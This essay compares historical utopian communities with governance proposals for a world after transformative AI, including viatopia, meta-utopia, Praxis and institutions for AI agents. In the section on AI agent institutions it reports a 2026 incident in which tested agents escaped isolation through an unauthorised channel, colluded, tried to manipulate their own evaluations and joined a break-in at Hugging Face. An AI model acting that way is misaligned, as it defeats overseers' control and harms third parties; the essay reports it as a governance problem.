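# What failed utopian communities teach about designing governance after transformative AI

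## Communities built on purpose, and why people compare them with plans for AI

Intentional communities, charter cities and seasteads are attempts to found a society under rules that its founders choose instead of inheriting. People have made such attempts for more than two centuries, and most ended early. Some philosophers and technologists expect artificial intelligence to change society so much that its present institutions will no longer fit, and have proposed new ones, such as federations of communities that people choose for themselves and new cities run with AI. Nobody has tried these proposals in the world their designers have in mind, so people now look to past communes, special zones and floating platforms, which come closest to a trial.

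### Three kinds of experiment

An intentional community is a group of mostly unrelated people who choose to live together under rules they set up for a shared purpose. Some definitions also set a minimum size. *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) uses one that requires at least five adults from more than one nuclear family. Shenker's 1986 criteria, listed in Cardiff Met's *10 Criteria for Intentional Community*, give final authority to the community or the people it appoints rather than to the individual. The term covers ecovillages, co-housing, the Israeli kibbutzim and communes, which pool property, income or both. In one of the best-known American cases, the British mill owner Robert Owen gathered some 900 people on 30,000 acres at New Harmony, Indiana, in 1825.

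A charter city is a new city or zone to which a state grants its own laws, courts or regulators. The economist Paul Romer proposed the idea in a 2009 talk, *Why the world needs charter cities*, and developed it in *Technologies, Rules, and Progress* (2010). In Romer's scheme, the leaders of a developing country pick an almost empty piece of land with room for about 10 million people, write new rules for it, and let anyone who likes the rules move in. A city manager with wide powers might run the city, much as administrators accountable to the Chinese government ran Shenzhen, though Romer's manager would answer to elected leaders. Or a foreign government might act as a partner, because investors trust its promises. In a second talk, *The world's first charter city?* (2011), Romer described how such a city might be created in Honduras.

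A seastead is a permanent dwelling at sea that its builders intend to keep outside the control of existing states. The Seasteading Institute, which Patri Friedman and the software engineer Wayne Gramlich founded in 2008, planned to launch a prototype in San Francisco Bay within two years, according to Opinio Juris' *Seasteading* (2008). A network state is a similar project in which an online community raises money and recruits members before seeking land and recognition.

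All of these begin with a small group that writes new rules and recruits people willing to live by them. The new settlement still depends on the larger society around it for customers, supplies and legal tolerance. The historian Yaacov Oved, in a passage reprinted on the blog New Savanna, observed that the only venture that prospered at New Harmony was the hotel, which lodged sightseers. Some of the same people are also involved in more than one kind of project. Besides starting the Seasteading Institute, Friedman co-founded a company to build charter cities in Honduras and set up a venture fund for startup cities, according to the biography in Startup Societies' *Patri Friedman*. The kinds of project differ most in what they require of members. The founders of a commune need people who share their purpose, while a charter city needs only residents who accept its laws.

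### Two centuries of attempts

Owen arrived in the United States in 1824 and set off the first American wave of secular communities, which peaked around 1826. A larger wave followed in the 1840s, after the writer Albert Brisbane and the newspaper editor Horace Greeley began to promote the French theorist Charles Fourier, whose followers called their communities phalanxes. John Humphrey Noyes's *History of American Socialisms* (1870), the main early count, lists eleven communities from the Owen years and thirty-four from the Fourier years. The historian Carl Guarneri, in the magazine *Communities*, counts twenty-nine phalanxes in eleven states between 1841 and 1859. The counts differ partly because Noyes included groups that arose from the same excitement but didn't adopt Fourier's scheme.

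Most of the communities whose size is known had only 100 to 200 members. Noyes estimated the communities' total membership at about 8,600, or perhaps twice that counting unrecorded ones, in a country of 17 million. He wrote of the forty-five that "all died young," but he had already excluded the older religious communities, including several of the longest-lived. Rubin and colleagues describe the wave of the 1840s and 1850s as mostly religious and perhaps the largest in American history.

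The first kibbutz was founded in Ottoman Palestine in 1910. In the 1960s and 1970s, young Americans who felt estranged from society started a new wave of communes. By 2019 the Foundation for Intentional Community, an umbrella organisation, listed more than 1,400 communities worldwide in its directory. Seasteads and charter cities followed in 2008 and 2009. The newest type is the network state, which the investor Balaji Srinivasan popularised in a 2022 book of that name.

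### What transformative AI would change

Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. The definition concerns only the effects, not how such a system works or whether one system or millions cause the change. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) notes that interest in the term has grown with recent breakthroughs in machine learning.

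*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives one of the fuller arguments for expecting a change on this scale. They estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of human beings. This difference hardly matters while the AI share is tiny, but once AI labour rivals human labour, total research effort grows much faster and invention speeds up. They conclude that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

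To show what accelerated change would feel like, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. Thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. But people still think at their old speed, and institutions keep their old schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the American drug regulator, which had to give 15 days' public notice of advisory meetings and held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out.

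On this view, AI would force people to create new institutions, because hardly any exist to settle some questions, such as what rights digital beings should have and who may own resources beyond Earth. AI might also allow institutions that aren't possible today, by making people rich and giving them much better tools for bargaining and making joint decisions.

The forecast rests on growth rates that may not hold, and it predicts slower progress wherever research needs costly or lengthy experiments. But even a much weaker forecast would justify the worry about institutions. Romer made the same point in 2010 without relying on AI, arguing that new technologies need new rules and that rules are harder to change than technologies. In his example, open access to the sea works while people fish by hand but ruins the fish stock once they have nets. Tradable catch quotas solved the problem, but only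 after trial and error and the collapse of several fisheries.

### Why anyone would look to communes for evidence

The designers of institutions for advanced AI may have to work without trial and error. They cannot test a constitution on a society that does not exist yet, and once it does exist, some choices may be hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect the usual method, in which institutions learn from their mistakes over human lifetimes, to be too slow. It therefore makes sense to study trials that other people have already run. Communes, charter cities and seasteads qualify, at least roughly, because somebody wrote down a set of rules, people agreed to live under them, and outsiders could see what happened.

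People were already studying failed communities for lessons in the 1850s. In 1851 A. J. Macdonald, a Scottish printer and admirer of Owen, sent a letter with twenty-one questions to people who had joined American experiments. He asked how each group got its land, who took the lead, whether anyone managed the money honestly, what members disagreed about, and when and why they broke up. He hoped the answers would guide later founders. Macdonald died of cholera in 1854 before publishing his book. Noyes later tracked down the manuscript, which covered sixty-nine experiments in 747 pages, and based his own history on it. Noyes called the United States a "laboratory" of socialisms.

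Noyes was not neutral, since he had founded the Oneida Community, a religious commune in New York State. He concluded that the secular communities failed because they lacked religious conversion. His facts are more useful than his theory, as he more or less admits in the preface.

Writers still call planned communities "laboratories". Devitt (2026), in *What is an Intentional Community?*, uses the word for today's communities, the summary of Romer's essay uses it for China's special economic zones, and Friedman's biography uses it for floating cities. The word overstates how much any of these resembles a controlled experiment, since no founder assigned members at random or changed one rule at a time while holding the rest fixed. The people who joined were also unusual, and they could generally go back to the society they had left, which a whole civilisation cannot do. The evidence is therefore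 a collection of case histories, with a few data sets large enough for statistics.

Some researchers would rather run proper experiments. Oswald (2025), in *Artificial Utopia*, proposes testing democratic institutions in computer simulations, where failures do less harm. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) suggests repeated trials on populations of AI agents, changing a rule between trials, for example to compare compulsory with voluntary peer review. The same paper says that principles from human institutions may not hold for AI populations, which is a serious objection to learning from communes at all.

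That objection is strongest where AI systems are themselves the members, and much weaker where people must still decide whether to join, obey, trust one another or leave, as they must in most proposals for life after transformative AI. By the paper's own account, experiments on agents can measure whether an institution meets its objectives, but not whether those objectives are legitimate. One can also infer that a simulation will capture the influence of personal ties only as well as its programmer already understands them, since a simulated settler has no savings sunk in the land and no children at the community's school.

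Few authors have compared communes with AI, and those who come close do so in passing. MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, remarks that utopianism "has a bad track record", even leaving aside the atrocities people have committed in its name. He proposes aiming instead for what he calls viatopia, an intermediate society on track for a near-best future. But his evidence is a series of utopias imagined in literature and philosophy, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, that now look dystopian. He does not examine any community that people actually built. The British magazine Prospect did compare seasteads with such communities, warning that intentional communities tend to flourish for a time and then fade. One of its examples was George Rapp's Harmony Society, which Noyes had listed among the successes.

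### What counts as failure

Ending early is the easiest kind of failure to measure. In her influential 1972 book *Commitment and Community*, the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter called a community successful if it lasted 25 years, about one generation. This test requires only founding and closing dates, so most of the statistics use length of life in some form. But the test can count a community as a failure when its members stopped because they had finished. Deborah Altus, in the Foundation for Intentional Community's *The Value of Community* (2017), describes three women in Pittsburgh who agreed to share a house for five to ten years, stayed for eleven and parted as friends. Their household was too small to be an intentional community by the five-adult rule, but larger communities can also end because their members have finished.

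A community can also fail by missing its own aims, however long it lasts. This definition of failure is fairer but much harder to measure. Rubin and colleagues tried to measure it by asking 215 existing communities to rate thirteen statements about how they made decisions, such as whether the process was fair and whether it left out some members' views. They found that a community's decision-making structure mattered more than any other factor. This is less surprising given that the statements were about decision-making and hardly covered a community's wider purpose. In most cases one person answered for the whole group, and the survey could not include communities that had already collapsed.

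A community's aims can also be achieved after it has ended. New Harmony broke up in 1827, yet Altus credits it with a lasting influence on public education, libraries and women's rights. The historian Donald Pitzer's term for this pattern is developmental communalism, in which a movement gives up communal living and carries on in another form. The Amana Colonies of Iowa did this in 1932, keeping their church and their jointly owned land. It is unclear how much credit New Harmony deserves, since many others also championed those reforms.

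The gravest failure is harm to members. More than 900 people died in 1978 at Jonestown, the Peoples Temple settlement in Guyana. How long a community lasts does not measure such harm, and can even be misleading. A community may survive because unhappy members would lose too much by leaving, from property to family ties.

For institutions after transformative AI, the order of importance probably changes, though this is an argument by analogy and not a research finding. Members of a bad commune that folds in two years are at least free of it, whereas nobody would get free of a bad political order that AI had helped make permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse count such lock-in, the fixing of values or institutions for a very long time, among the main dangers of the period.

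The ways in which communities come to fail are fairly few:

- Founders gain a control that members can neither correct nor end, a condition known as founder capture.
- Leaving is so easy that the most capable members go as soon as they have a better life to go to.
- Leaving costs so much that members put up with harm.
- Trust runs out, because nobody can tell committed members from half-hearted ones.
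- Money runs out, often after the founders have bought more land than they can pay for.
- The host state, on whose territory or tolerance the community depends, withdraws its permission.
- A state whose permission the founders never sought asserts its authority anyway.
- The rules change so easily that no promise holds, or are so rigid that the community cannot adapt.

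## The institutions now proposed for a world with advanced AI

The proposals for life after transformative AI differ greatly in scale. William MacAskill's viatopia and Robert Nozick's meta-utopia are plans for a whole civilisation. The company Praxis wants to build one city. A few researchers are designing institutions whose members would be AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Most of these plans exist only on paper. Each depends on conditions that past communities often lacked, such as honest founders or a real chance to leave.

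### Viatopia and the long reflection

In a January 2026 essay, MacAskill observes that companies are racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans, while almost nobody has said what should come after it. He describes a viatopia as a stopping place on the way to somewhere better. A society could aim for one without knowing its final destination, just as a teenager with no career in mind can still know that a good education keeps options open.

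A footnote defines a viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half the value of getting the best feasible outcome for certain. The best feasible outcome is the one at the 99.99th percentile of all the ways the future could go, judged from today. The probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign, and an outcome means the whole history of a society.

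This condition is weaker than it sounds. If extinction has a value of zero, a society with a 60% chance of the best feasible outcome and a 40% chance of extinction would meet it. A dictatorship would also meet it if the dictator were likely enough to use power well. MacAskill notes that on some moral views no future could be near-best if a dictator had seized power to bring it about, but the definition leaves that judgement to the reader's own moral view.

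The long reflection is an older idea that MacAskill promoted with the philosopher Toby Ord. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then debate what a good life is and what the most flourishing society would be. MacAskill now treats this as one of several possible viatopias. The reflection might not take long, since superintelligence could do a great deal of thinking in a short time.

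To say what a viatopia would contain, MacAskill borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. "Societal primary goods" are the equivalent for a whole society. MacAskill's provisional list consists of:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technology
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
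- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

A viatopia would also need ways to steer itself. It should keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time, and make decisions that help people get what they value. These arrangements should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, though this would also make them hard to correct.

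MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two alternatives. Utopians choose an ideal end state and aim for it, but MacAskill expects our descendants would find any such ideal abhorrent. Piecemeal reformers, who follow the philosopher Karl Popper, fix the most urgent problem and then the next. MacAskill likes much of this approach but thinks it fails when many huge problems arrive at once, because it gives no way to rank them. For example, it gives people no way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

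One reader, Simon, asked for cases in which a viatopian and a piecemeal reformer would act differently, since reformers also want wealth, peace and safety. MacAskill's own example doesn't settle the question, because the list of goods supports both speeding up, for the sake of abundance, and slowing down, to keep catastrophic risk low. Without weights on the goods, the viatopian, like the reformer, has to rank problems by judgement.

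Another reader, David Mathers, pointed out that the essay never mentions concentrated power or wealth. This seems a serious gap, because the formal definition allows a benevolent dictatorship. In a related exchange, Simon suggested that competitive markets, with the right taxes and antitrust rules, might be the best route to viatopia. Ord replied that the standard theorem about markets guarantees only that nobody can gain without someone else losing, which can be true even when one person has everything and eight billion live in misery. A list of goods doesn't fill the gap either, since a society could have abundance, advanced technology and peace while a handful of people controlled all three. MacAskill has promised later essays on what viatopia might look like in practice, which may address this.

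Mathers also asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's examples of the teenager and the travellers suggest that good stopping places are easier to recognise than good destinations. But people know that education keeps options open because millions of earlier teenagers have gone through it, and there is no such experience of a transition to superintelligence. This answer to Mathers is therefore most convincing for goods that almost any society has needed, such as peace, and least convincing for new institutions of deliberation.

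The cryptographer Wei Dai worries about those institutions because he doubts that better arguments would win. People disagree about which arguments are better, and in Dai's view most lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. He also thinks people adopt moral positions partly to gain status and have strong reasons not to admit it. Dai thinks AI will probably make these problems worse, or at least not reduce them enough, and that only a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy would solve them.

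*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of such proposals on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds a paradox in the long reflection. To become safe enough to reflect, humanity would probably have to make huge, irreversible decisions about world government, settling space and the use of AI, which are the same decisions it was supposed to reflect on first. Nobody has said, either, who would have to declare the reflection finished.

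### Meta-utopia

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick proposed letting people who disagree about the good society live in different ones. He began with a thought experiment in which anyone can imagine a world and live in it, and everyone in that world is free to leave and imagine another. A world is stable only if none of its inhabitants would rather move to a different world that could itself last with its inhabitants free to leave. Nobody in a stable world can exploit anyone else for long, because the victims would leave.

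What Nozick called a framework for utopia replaces imagined worlds with real communities. People may form whatever communities they like, nobody may force a vision of the good life on others, and everybody may leave. The framework is libertarian, but the communities need not be. A community could pool all property or restrict its members in ways Nozick would never allow a state to. The members' consent makes this acceptable, and their freedom to leave is the main evidence of their consent.

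In the thought experiment, people can leave without difficulty and always have somewhere better to go. Nozick knew that in the real world people need time and money to learn about other communities, some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives, and neighbouring communities can interfere with one another. A central authority would therefore have to prevent invasions and enforce the right to leave. Children pose a harder problem because they never chose the community they grow up in.

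The blogger Scott Alexander's Archipelago is a version of the same idea. People with shared values settle their own islands and live as they please, while a central government called UniGov keeps the peace and protects everyone's right to move. MacAskill counts both schemes as possible viatopias, along with a "morally exploratory world" described in an earlier book, in which the best societies would win out over time because people freely chose them. The morally exploratory world depends on the assumption that the societies that attract the most people are also the best ones, which Nozick's argument from liberty doesn't need.

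Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, calls meta-utopia the nearest thing to a consensus in the AI-alignment and effective-altruist communities about what a desirable society after advanced AI would look like, but complains that hardly anyone has examined how it would work. Ramsahoye describes such a world with two variables. Cultural integrity is how well a community keeps its way of life as newcomers join and children grow up. Membrane permeability is how easily people and ideas cross its borders. Combining high and low values of each gives four possible futures.

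| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong cultures** | Meta-dystopian enclosure: every community is sealed and nobody can leave | Meta-utopian uplift: many distinct communities, with free movement among them |
| **Weak cultures** | Cultural collapse: communities lose their identity and cannot start new ones | Monocultural takeover: one culture spreads everywhere and replaces the rest |

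Ramsahoye considers today's world closer to enclosure than to meta-utopia. Most people cannot freely choose their country, and states own nearly all the land, so a group that dislikes every existing society has nowhere to found a new one. Ramsahoye sees charter cities as the closest approximation today to a right to found a new society.

Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote that part of the paper, calls the main difficulty the symmetry problem. A community that fears absorption by a stronger culture can close its borders and filter what its members read. But the same measures trap members, silence dissent and stop the community from learning from others. If it reopens, it risks absorption again. Aggarwal concludes that meta-utopia is possible only if communities can keep out hostile influence while letting in everything else, and that nobody yet knows whether they can. The paper is useful for sorting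 dangers, but it doesn't measure either variable for any real community, so it gives no indication of how wide the safe region is.

Advanced AI could make the problem worse. States or movements could use it to tailor propaganda to each person's weaknesses, which would make open borders riskier, and a closed society could use it to screen every incoming message. Ramsahoye also imagines states that design their members' minds so that nobody wants to leave. In that case a legal right to leave would protect nobody, and staying would no longer be evidence that people were content.

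Ramsahoye proposes a democratic world federation to hold such a world together, one that guarantees the freedom to leave, enter and create communities. AI representatives, each trained to speak for one culture, might negotiate in a "moral parliament". The federation would also restrain cultures that try to expand at others' expense. If it were impossible to defend against their influence, Ramsahoye would exclude them from the system or even eliminate them. Communities that trap their members could also expect non-violent intervention from outside.

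These are very large powers for a scheme meant to stop anyone from imposing a vision on others. *Mapping Positive Visions* points out that somebody must be able to overrule any community that refuses to let its members go, and that nobody can escape that enforcer's authority. If the federation itself were bad, people could protect themselves only through voice, meaning the power to change an institution from within by voting, protest or bargaining. Nozick's answer was to keep the central authority small. That may be harder after transformative AI, because an enforcer would need enough power to restrain communities with very advanced AI of their own.

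### Praxis and its "neostate"

Praxis, a New York company that fits the usual description of a network state, is trying to build a new society now. Its website, *Neostate*, calls Praxis the first "neostate", a society that begins online, shares a culture and uses superintelligence to act together. In an illustration on the site, AI software gathers members' preferences, turns them into a proposal and carries it out. A constitution and human oversight would guide the process. Praxis also uses "superintelligence" for software that introduces members to one another, so it evidently means something much more modest than MacAskill does.

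In September 2026 the company announced a site. *Tecno-utopistas querem construir uma cidade para o mundo pós-IA* (Bubola, 2026), a report for The New York Times, describes an agreement to build a physical city in Uruguay after a long worldwide search. The agreement is real, but much of the rest is still only a plan.

The existing buildings belong to a separate project, +Colonia, a new residential district along eight kilometres of coast near the town of Colonia del Sacramento. Il Post's *Il progetto per costruire una città futuristica per ricchi stranieri in Uruguay* (2026) explains that Praxis signed with the district's Argentine developer, which plans to invest $290 million, has several buildings under construction and says it has sold hundreds of apartments. Praxis had raised almost $20 million by 2023, partly from a venture fund of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In 2024 a cryptocurrency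 firm, Gem Digital, offered it a credit line of $500 million. So far, Praxis's members have met in person only at parties in New York.

Under the agreement, Praxis should start buying land inside +Colonia by the end of 2027. Its chief executive, Dryden Brown, planned to move to Uruguay in December 2026 and open the first buildings to members the following year. Praxis says these will be existing +Colonia buildings. Its pictures of stone colonnades and long pools are concept renderings. The company says that 4,500 members of its online community want to move, but a declaration on a website is easy to make. Pérez (2026), in *“Nación” de personas con “estándares de belleza europeo-occidentales”*, reports that nobody knows how many "Praxians" there are, and that the $1 billion announced for Uruguay is a projection with no commitment behind it. The investor Peter Thiel declined to invest directly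 because he doubted that the company could carry out the project.

Self-government looks even more distant than the buildings. The website describes an "autonomous political entity", but Uruguay's governing coalition, the Frente Amplio, has shown no interest in hosting one. In October the local branch of the MPP, one of its factions, welcomed investment that creates jobs but rejected any special regime or territorial autonomy (la diaria, *MPP de Colonia advirtió que comunidad Praxis deberá ajustarse a las leyes*, 2026). The following month Alejandro Sánchez, the secretary of the presidency, met the coalition's local councillors and ruled out any legal exceptions for the community (la diaria, *Alejandro Sánchez se reunió con ediles del FA de Colonia*, 2026).

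On present terms, Praxis would be a housing development with an unusual membership, under ordinary Uruguayan law. That may suit many of its members. According to Il Post, Uruguay is politically stable and already offers newcomers tax exemptions and a quick route to residence. The company could also try out AI-assisted decisions about matters that any residents' association controls, such as shared buildings and budgets. But it couldn't make its own criminal law, run its own courts or set its own taxes, so it would test only a small part of what "neostate" implies.

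Praxis also depends heavily on its leadership. The phrase "human oversight" leaves open which humans would oversee the software and whether residents could remove them. Software that gathers preferences and drafts proposals gives considerable power to whoever configures it, because that person chooses the questions residents are asked and the options they are offered. That person may also be less visible to residents than the chair of a meeting was to members of older communities.

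### Institutions for populations of AI agents

Some researchers are designing institutions whose members are AI agents. Such institutions are already needed. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, by the social scientist Petter Törnberg, opens with an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up tasks, developed shared conventions and did things that a single agent probably could not have done. They also organised attempts to manipulate their own evaluations, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face to learn more about the tests.

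Törnberg concludes that it isn't enough to align each agent separately, because the rules under which agents interact also determine what they do together. The paper derives seven principles from research on human institutions, in particular the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources. Törnberg applies them to science done by AI agents:

1. Those who benefit from a shared resource should contribute to it. The operator of an agent might earn credits by reviewing papers and spend them by submitting new ones. Agents could respond with superficial reviews, so somebody has to review the reviews.
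2. Authority should depend on performance and be open to challenge. Editors would keep their positions by making good decisions, and authors could appeal to an independent body. Over time, however, promotion by past performance may concentrate power among established reviewers.
3. Institutions should separate tasks that call for different kinds of judgement. Reviewers would decide whether a finding is sound, and a separate process would decide how much attention it deserves.
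4. Evaluators should be independent of one another. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence.
5. Results should stay open to correction after publication, with rewards for agents that replicate or challenge them.
6. People should set the goals and the acceptable risks, and leave the methods to the agents. If the goals are too narrow, agents may neglect unexpected discoveries.
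7. Designers should watch how the rules work in practice and revise them, since agents may develop informal customs that get around the formal ones.

Human institutions rely on lasting identities and reputations, but an operator can copy an AI agent, replace it or change its settings overnight. Törnberg therefore proposes holding the human or corporate operator responsible and keeping records of which model did what. This differs greatly from the commune, which relied heavily on members' reputations among their neighbours to enforce its rules.

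Törnberg has built a working example called MoltJournal, a scientific journal for research agents with a machine-readable constitution and a public log of decisions. It shows that programmers can turn such principles into code, but it doesn't show that the principles lead to better science. Törnberg designed the journal and runs it, as the paper discloses, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

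*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) starts instead from a complete list of the institutions a society needs. The list comes from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue common goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Ruan splits each function into the same four, which gives sixteen institutions, then splits again to get sixty-four yes-or-no questions. The paper applies the questions to OpenClaw, an open system in which people run their own agents, and to Moltbook, a social network where more than 770,000 agents had registered.

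At most 19% of the sixty-four functions were present, or about twelve. The figure ranged from 17% to 30% under different assumptions. The agents had plenty of technical infrastructure but almost no active government and no shared values to base it on. Nothing connected the few institutions that existed. Ruan found similar gaps in other software built for agents, and takes this as a sign that markets don't supply such institutions on their own.

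The percentage measures only how much of Parsons' scheme Ruan could find in public documents. A society might do well without some of the sixteen institutions or badly with all of them. Ruan concedes that Parsons assumed societies tend to hold together, whereas some agents will treat every rule as an obstacle to get around. Ruan therefore proposes enforcing rules with financial penalties and cryptography instead of relying on the agents' goodwill.

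Ruan wants designers to set up the institutions early, before habits become hard to change, while Törnberg doubts that anyone can know in advance which rules will work. The OpenAI incident partly supports both views. The agents formed conventions quickly, which is a reason to start early, but OpenAI's intended rule of isolation failed in a way its designers had not planned for.

Both authors leave final authority with people. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further. It treats some AI systems as a fourth power in society, alongside the people, the state and business, and proposes constitutional checks and balances among all four. None of these designs explains how people would keep control if the agents became much more capable than their overseers.

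### What the proposals take for granted

Someone has to start each of these institutions, and the proposals are weakest on that point. *Mapping Positive Visions* observes that most accounts of a good future describe a stable end state and skip the dangerous period before it, when AI is advancing fast and nobody has settled who will hold power. Whoever sets up a long reflection or a world federation during that period would have a founder's opportunities to keep control. A proposal can therefore depend on a trustworthy founder even if its finished design includes no role for one.

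The table compares the proposals against six conditions. Few of the proposals list their assumptions in this form, so most entries are inferences from how each institution would have to work.

| Condition | Viatopia and the long reflection | Meta-utopia | Praxis | Institutions for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trustworthy founder | Needed to set up the reflection and to end it | Needed above all in the authority that protects the right to leave | Needed; a private company leads the project | Needed in the people who set goals and run the agents |
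| Free exit | Not available from a whole civilisation | Essential; it is the main protection against abuse | Members can move away, but may have money tied up in homes | Not a safeguard for agents; operators can withdraw or replace them |
| Enough trust | People who disagree must accept the results of a common debate | Members must trust one another, and communities must trust the common authority | People who met online must settle together | Records, reviews and appeals replace much of it |
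| Abundance | Wanted as a societal primary good | Needed at least as spare land and resources for new communities | Needs rich members or patient investors | Needs enough computing power for agents to check one another |
| A tolerant host state | Needs agreement among the most powerful states | Existing states must open their borders and give up some authority | Needed for autonomy; Uruguay's government has ruled out legal exceptions | Needs laws that hold operators responsible |
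| Rules that can be corrected | Essential, but the institutions must also be hard to overturn | Communities may change their rules; the right to leave must stay fixed | Depends on a promised constitution | Essential; Törnberg makes revision a principle |

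## How long communities last and what ends them

After a community closes, its former members can usually name one of the six conditions as missing. But communities that last for generations often lack one too, so a single case can't show which weaknesses are fatal. Researchers have therefore compared large numbers of communes, mostly American, and counted how many survived.

### Religious and secular communes before 1900

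Stephan and Stephan (1973), in *Religion and the Survival of Utopian Communities*, studied all 143 communities that began between 1776 and 1900 in what are now the 48 contiguous American states and left readily available records. Communities whose members all practised one faith tended to last longer than those that favoured several religions or none. According to the summary by Bader, Mencken and Parker in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (2006), 63% of the religious communities still existed after ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones.

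These figures are easier to compare with others as a yearly risk of dissolution, the chance that a community alive at the start of a year ends during it. If this risk, r, is the same every year, a community's chance of lasting ten years is (1 − r)¹⁰. For the secular communities this chance is 0.17, and the tenth root of 0.17 is about 0.84, so r is about 16%. For the religious ones it is 0.63, and the tenth root of 0.63 is about 0.955, so r is about 4.5%. At those rates, half of the secular communities would be gone within four years and half of the religious ones within fifteen.

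Other studies also found that religious communities did better. Robert Hine found that religious communes in California lasted 20 years on average and secular ones 10, though the sample had only 17 communes. Thies (2000), in *The Success of American Communes*, studied 281 communes founded between 1683 and 1937 and found that pietist sects were more likely to succeed. These results are not fully independent, because the same communes must appear in several of the samples.

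Bader and colleagues describe an explanation from the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge. Members of a religious commune expect their main reward in the next life, so a bad harvest doesn't prove that they were wrong to join. A secular commune promises a better life now, and its members can compare that promise every day with what they could have outside. Religious communes also have a doctrine about who may lead, which may prevent some quarrels. Another possible explanation is that religious communes demanded more of their members. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) recorded the rules and rituals of 83 nineteenth-century American communes to test whether demanding requirements, such as celibacy or the surrender of property, help a commune last, and found partial support for the idea.

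### Communes in the 1990s

Bader and colleagues suspected that other factors explained why religious communities seemed to last longer. They took 550 North American communities from the Fellowship for Intentional Community's 1995 directory and tried to find out which still existed in 2000. They determined the status of 399 from directories, newsletters, phone listings and internet searches. They wrote to the last known addresses of the other 151, got 55 replies, and dropped the remaining 96 from the study.

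Bader and colleagues could trace 454 of the original 550 communities after five years, and 85 of those (19%) had disbanded, a yearly risk of about 4%. This estimate is probably too low, since they think many of the missing 96 had also folded. If all 96 had, a third of the original communities would have closed in five years, a yearly risk of nearly 8%.

Religious communes still did better in the simple comparison, but by much less than in the nineteenth century. The table converts the main results into yearly risks, again assuming the risk stays constant.

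| Study | Communities | Result | Implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephan and Stephan | Religious, 1776–1900 | 63% alive after 10 years | 4.5% |
| | Secular, 1776–1900 | 17% alive after 10 years | 16% |
| Hine, as reported by Bader and colleagues | Religious, California | Average life 20 years | 5% |
| | Secular, California | Average life 10 years | 10% |
| Bader and colleagues | Religious, 1995–2000 | 86% alive after 5 years | 3% |
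| | Secular, 1995–2000 | 78% alive after 5 years | 5% |

The older studies follow communities from their founding, while Bader and colleagues started with communities that already existed in 1995, many of which had survived their most dangerous years. A commune that opened in 1996 and closed in 1998 would not be in their data. Comparing these studies therefore doesn't show that secular communes became three times safer.

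They then used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of survival when the others stay fixed. (The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of closing.) This analysis covered only 233 communities because many had left questions blank. Larger communes, older communes and communes that owned their land were clearly more likely to survive. Religion no longer had a statistically significant effect, and neither did having a recognised leader, charging a fee to join, sharing income, eating together or living in the countryside.

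The paper greatly overstates the effect of size. It says that each 1% increase in membership made a commune 60% more likely to survive, but 1% of an average commune of 18 people is less than a fifth of a person. The coefficient, 0.472, applies to the natural logarithm of membership, so doubling the membership multiplies the odds of survival by about 1.4 (2^0.472), and a 1% increase raises them by about half a percent.

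Communes that owned their land had about 2.5 times the odds of surviving, but the difference in probability is smaller than that may suggest. If a commune that rents has an 80% chance of surviving five years, its odds are four to one. Odds 2.5 times as high are ten to one, or a chance of about 91%. Ownership may protect a commune from eviction by a landlord, or it may only indicate that the commune has money.

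Religion most likely matters less for modern communes than it did in 1840, but how much less is still unclear. Bader and colleagues go too far when they conclude that earlier researchers "almost invariably reached the wrong conclusion" about religion. They estimate that religion raises the odds of survival by almost half, but the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. If the 233 communes closed at the same rate as the full sample, only about 44 of them did, which is very few for a model with nine characteristics. The model also holds age fixed, and the religious communes were about three and a half years older on average. If religion helped them reach that age, holding it fixed removes part of religion's effect from the estimate.

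"Religious" had also become a looser category. The directory's spiritual paths ranged from Roman Catholic to Pagan, and the data did not show how strict each group was. Few of the modern communities that Rubin and colleagues surveyed demanded the sacrifices common in the nineteenth century, such as giving up all personal property.

### New communes and old ones

The yearly risks above are averages, but a commune's risk changes as it ages. *Paradise Lost* (Kitts, 2009) analysed the closures of American communes from 1609 to 1965 and found strong evidence that maturing lowers a commune's risk of folding, while growing old raises it. A secular commune's risk in its first year was therefore probably higher than the 16% average.

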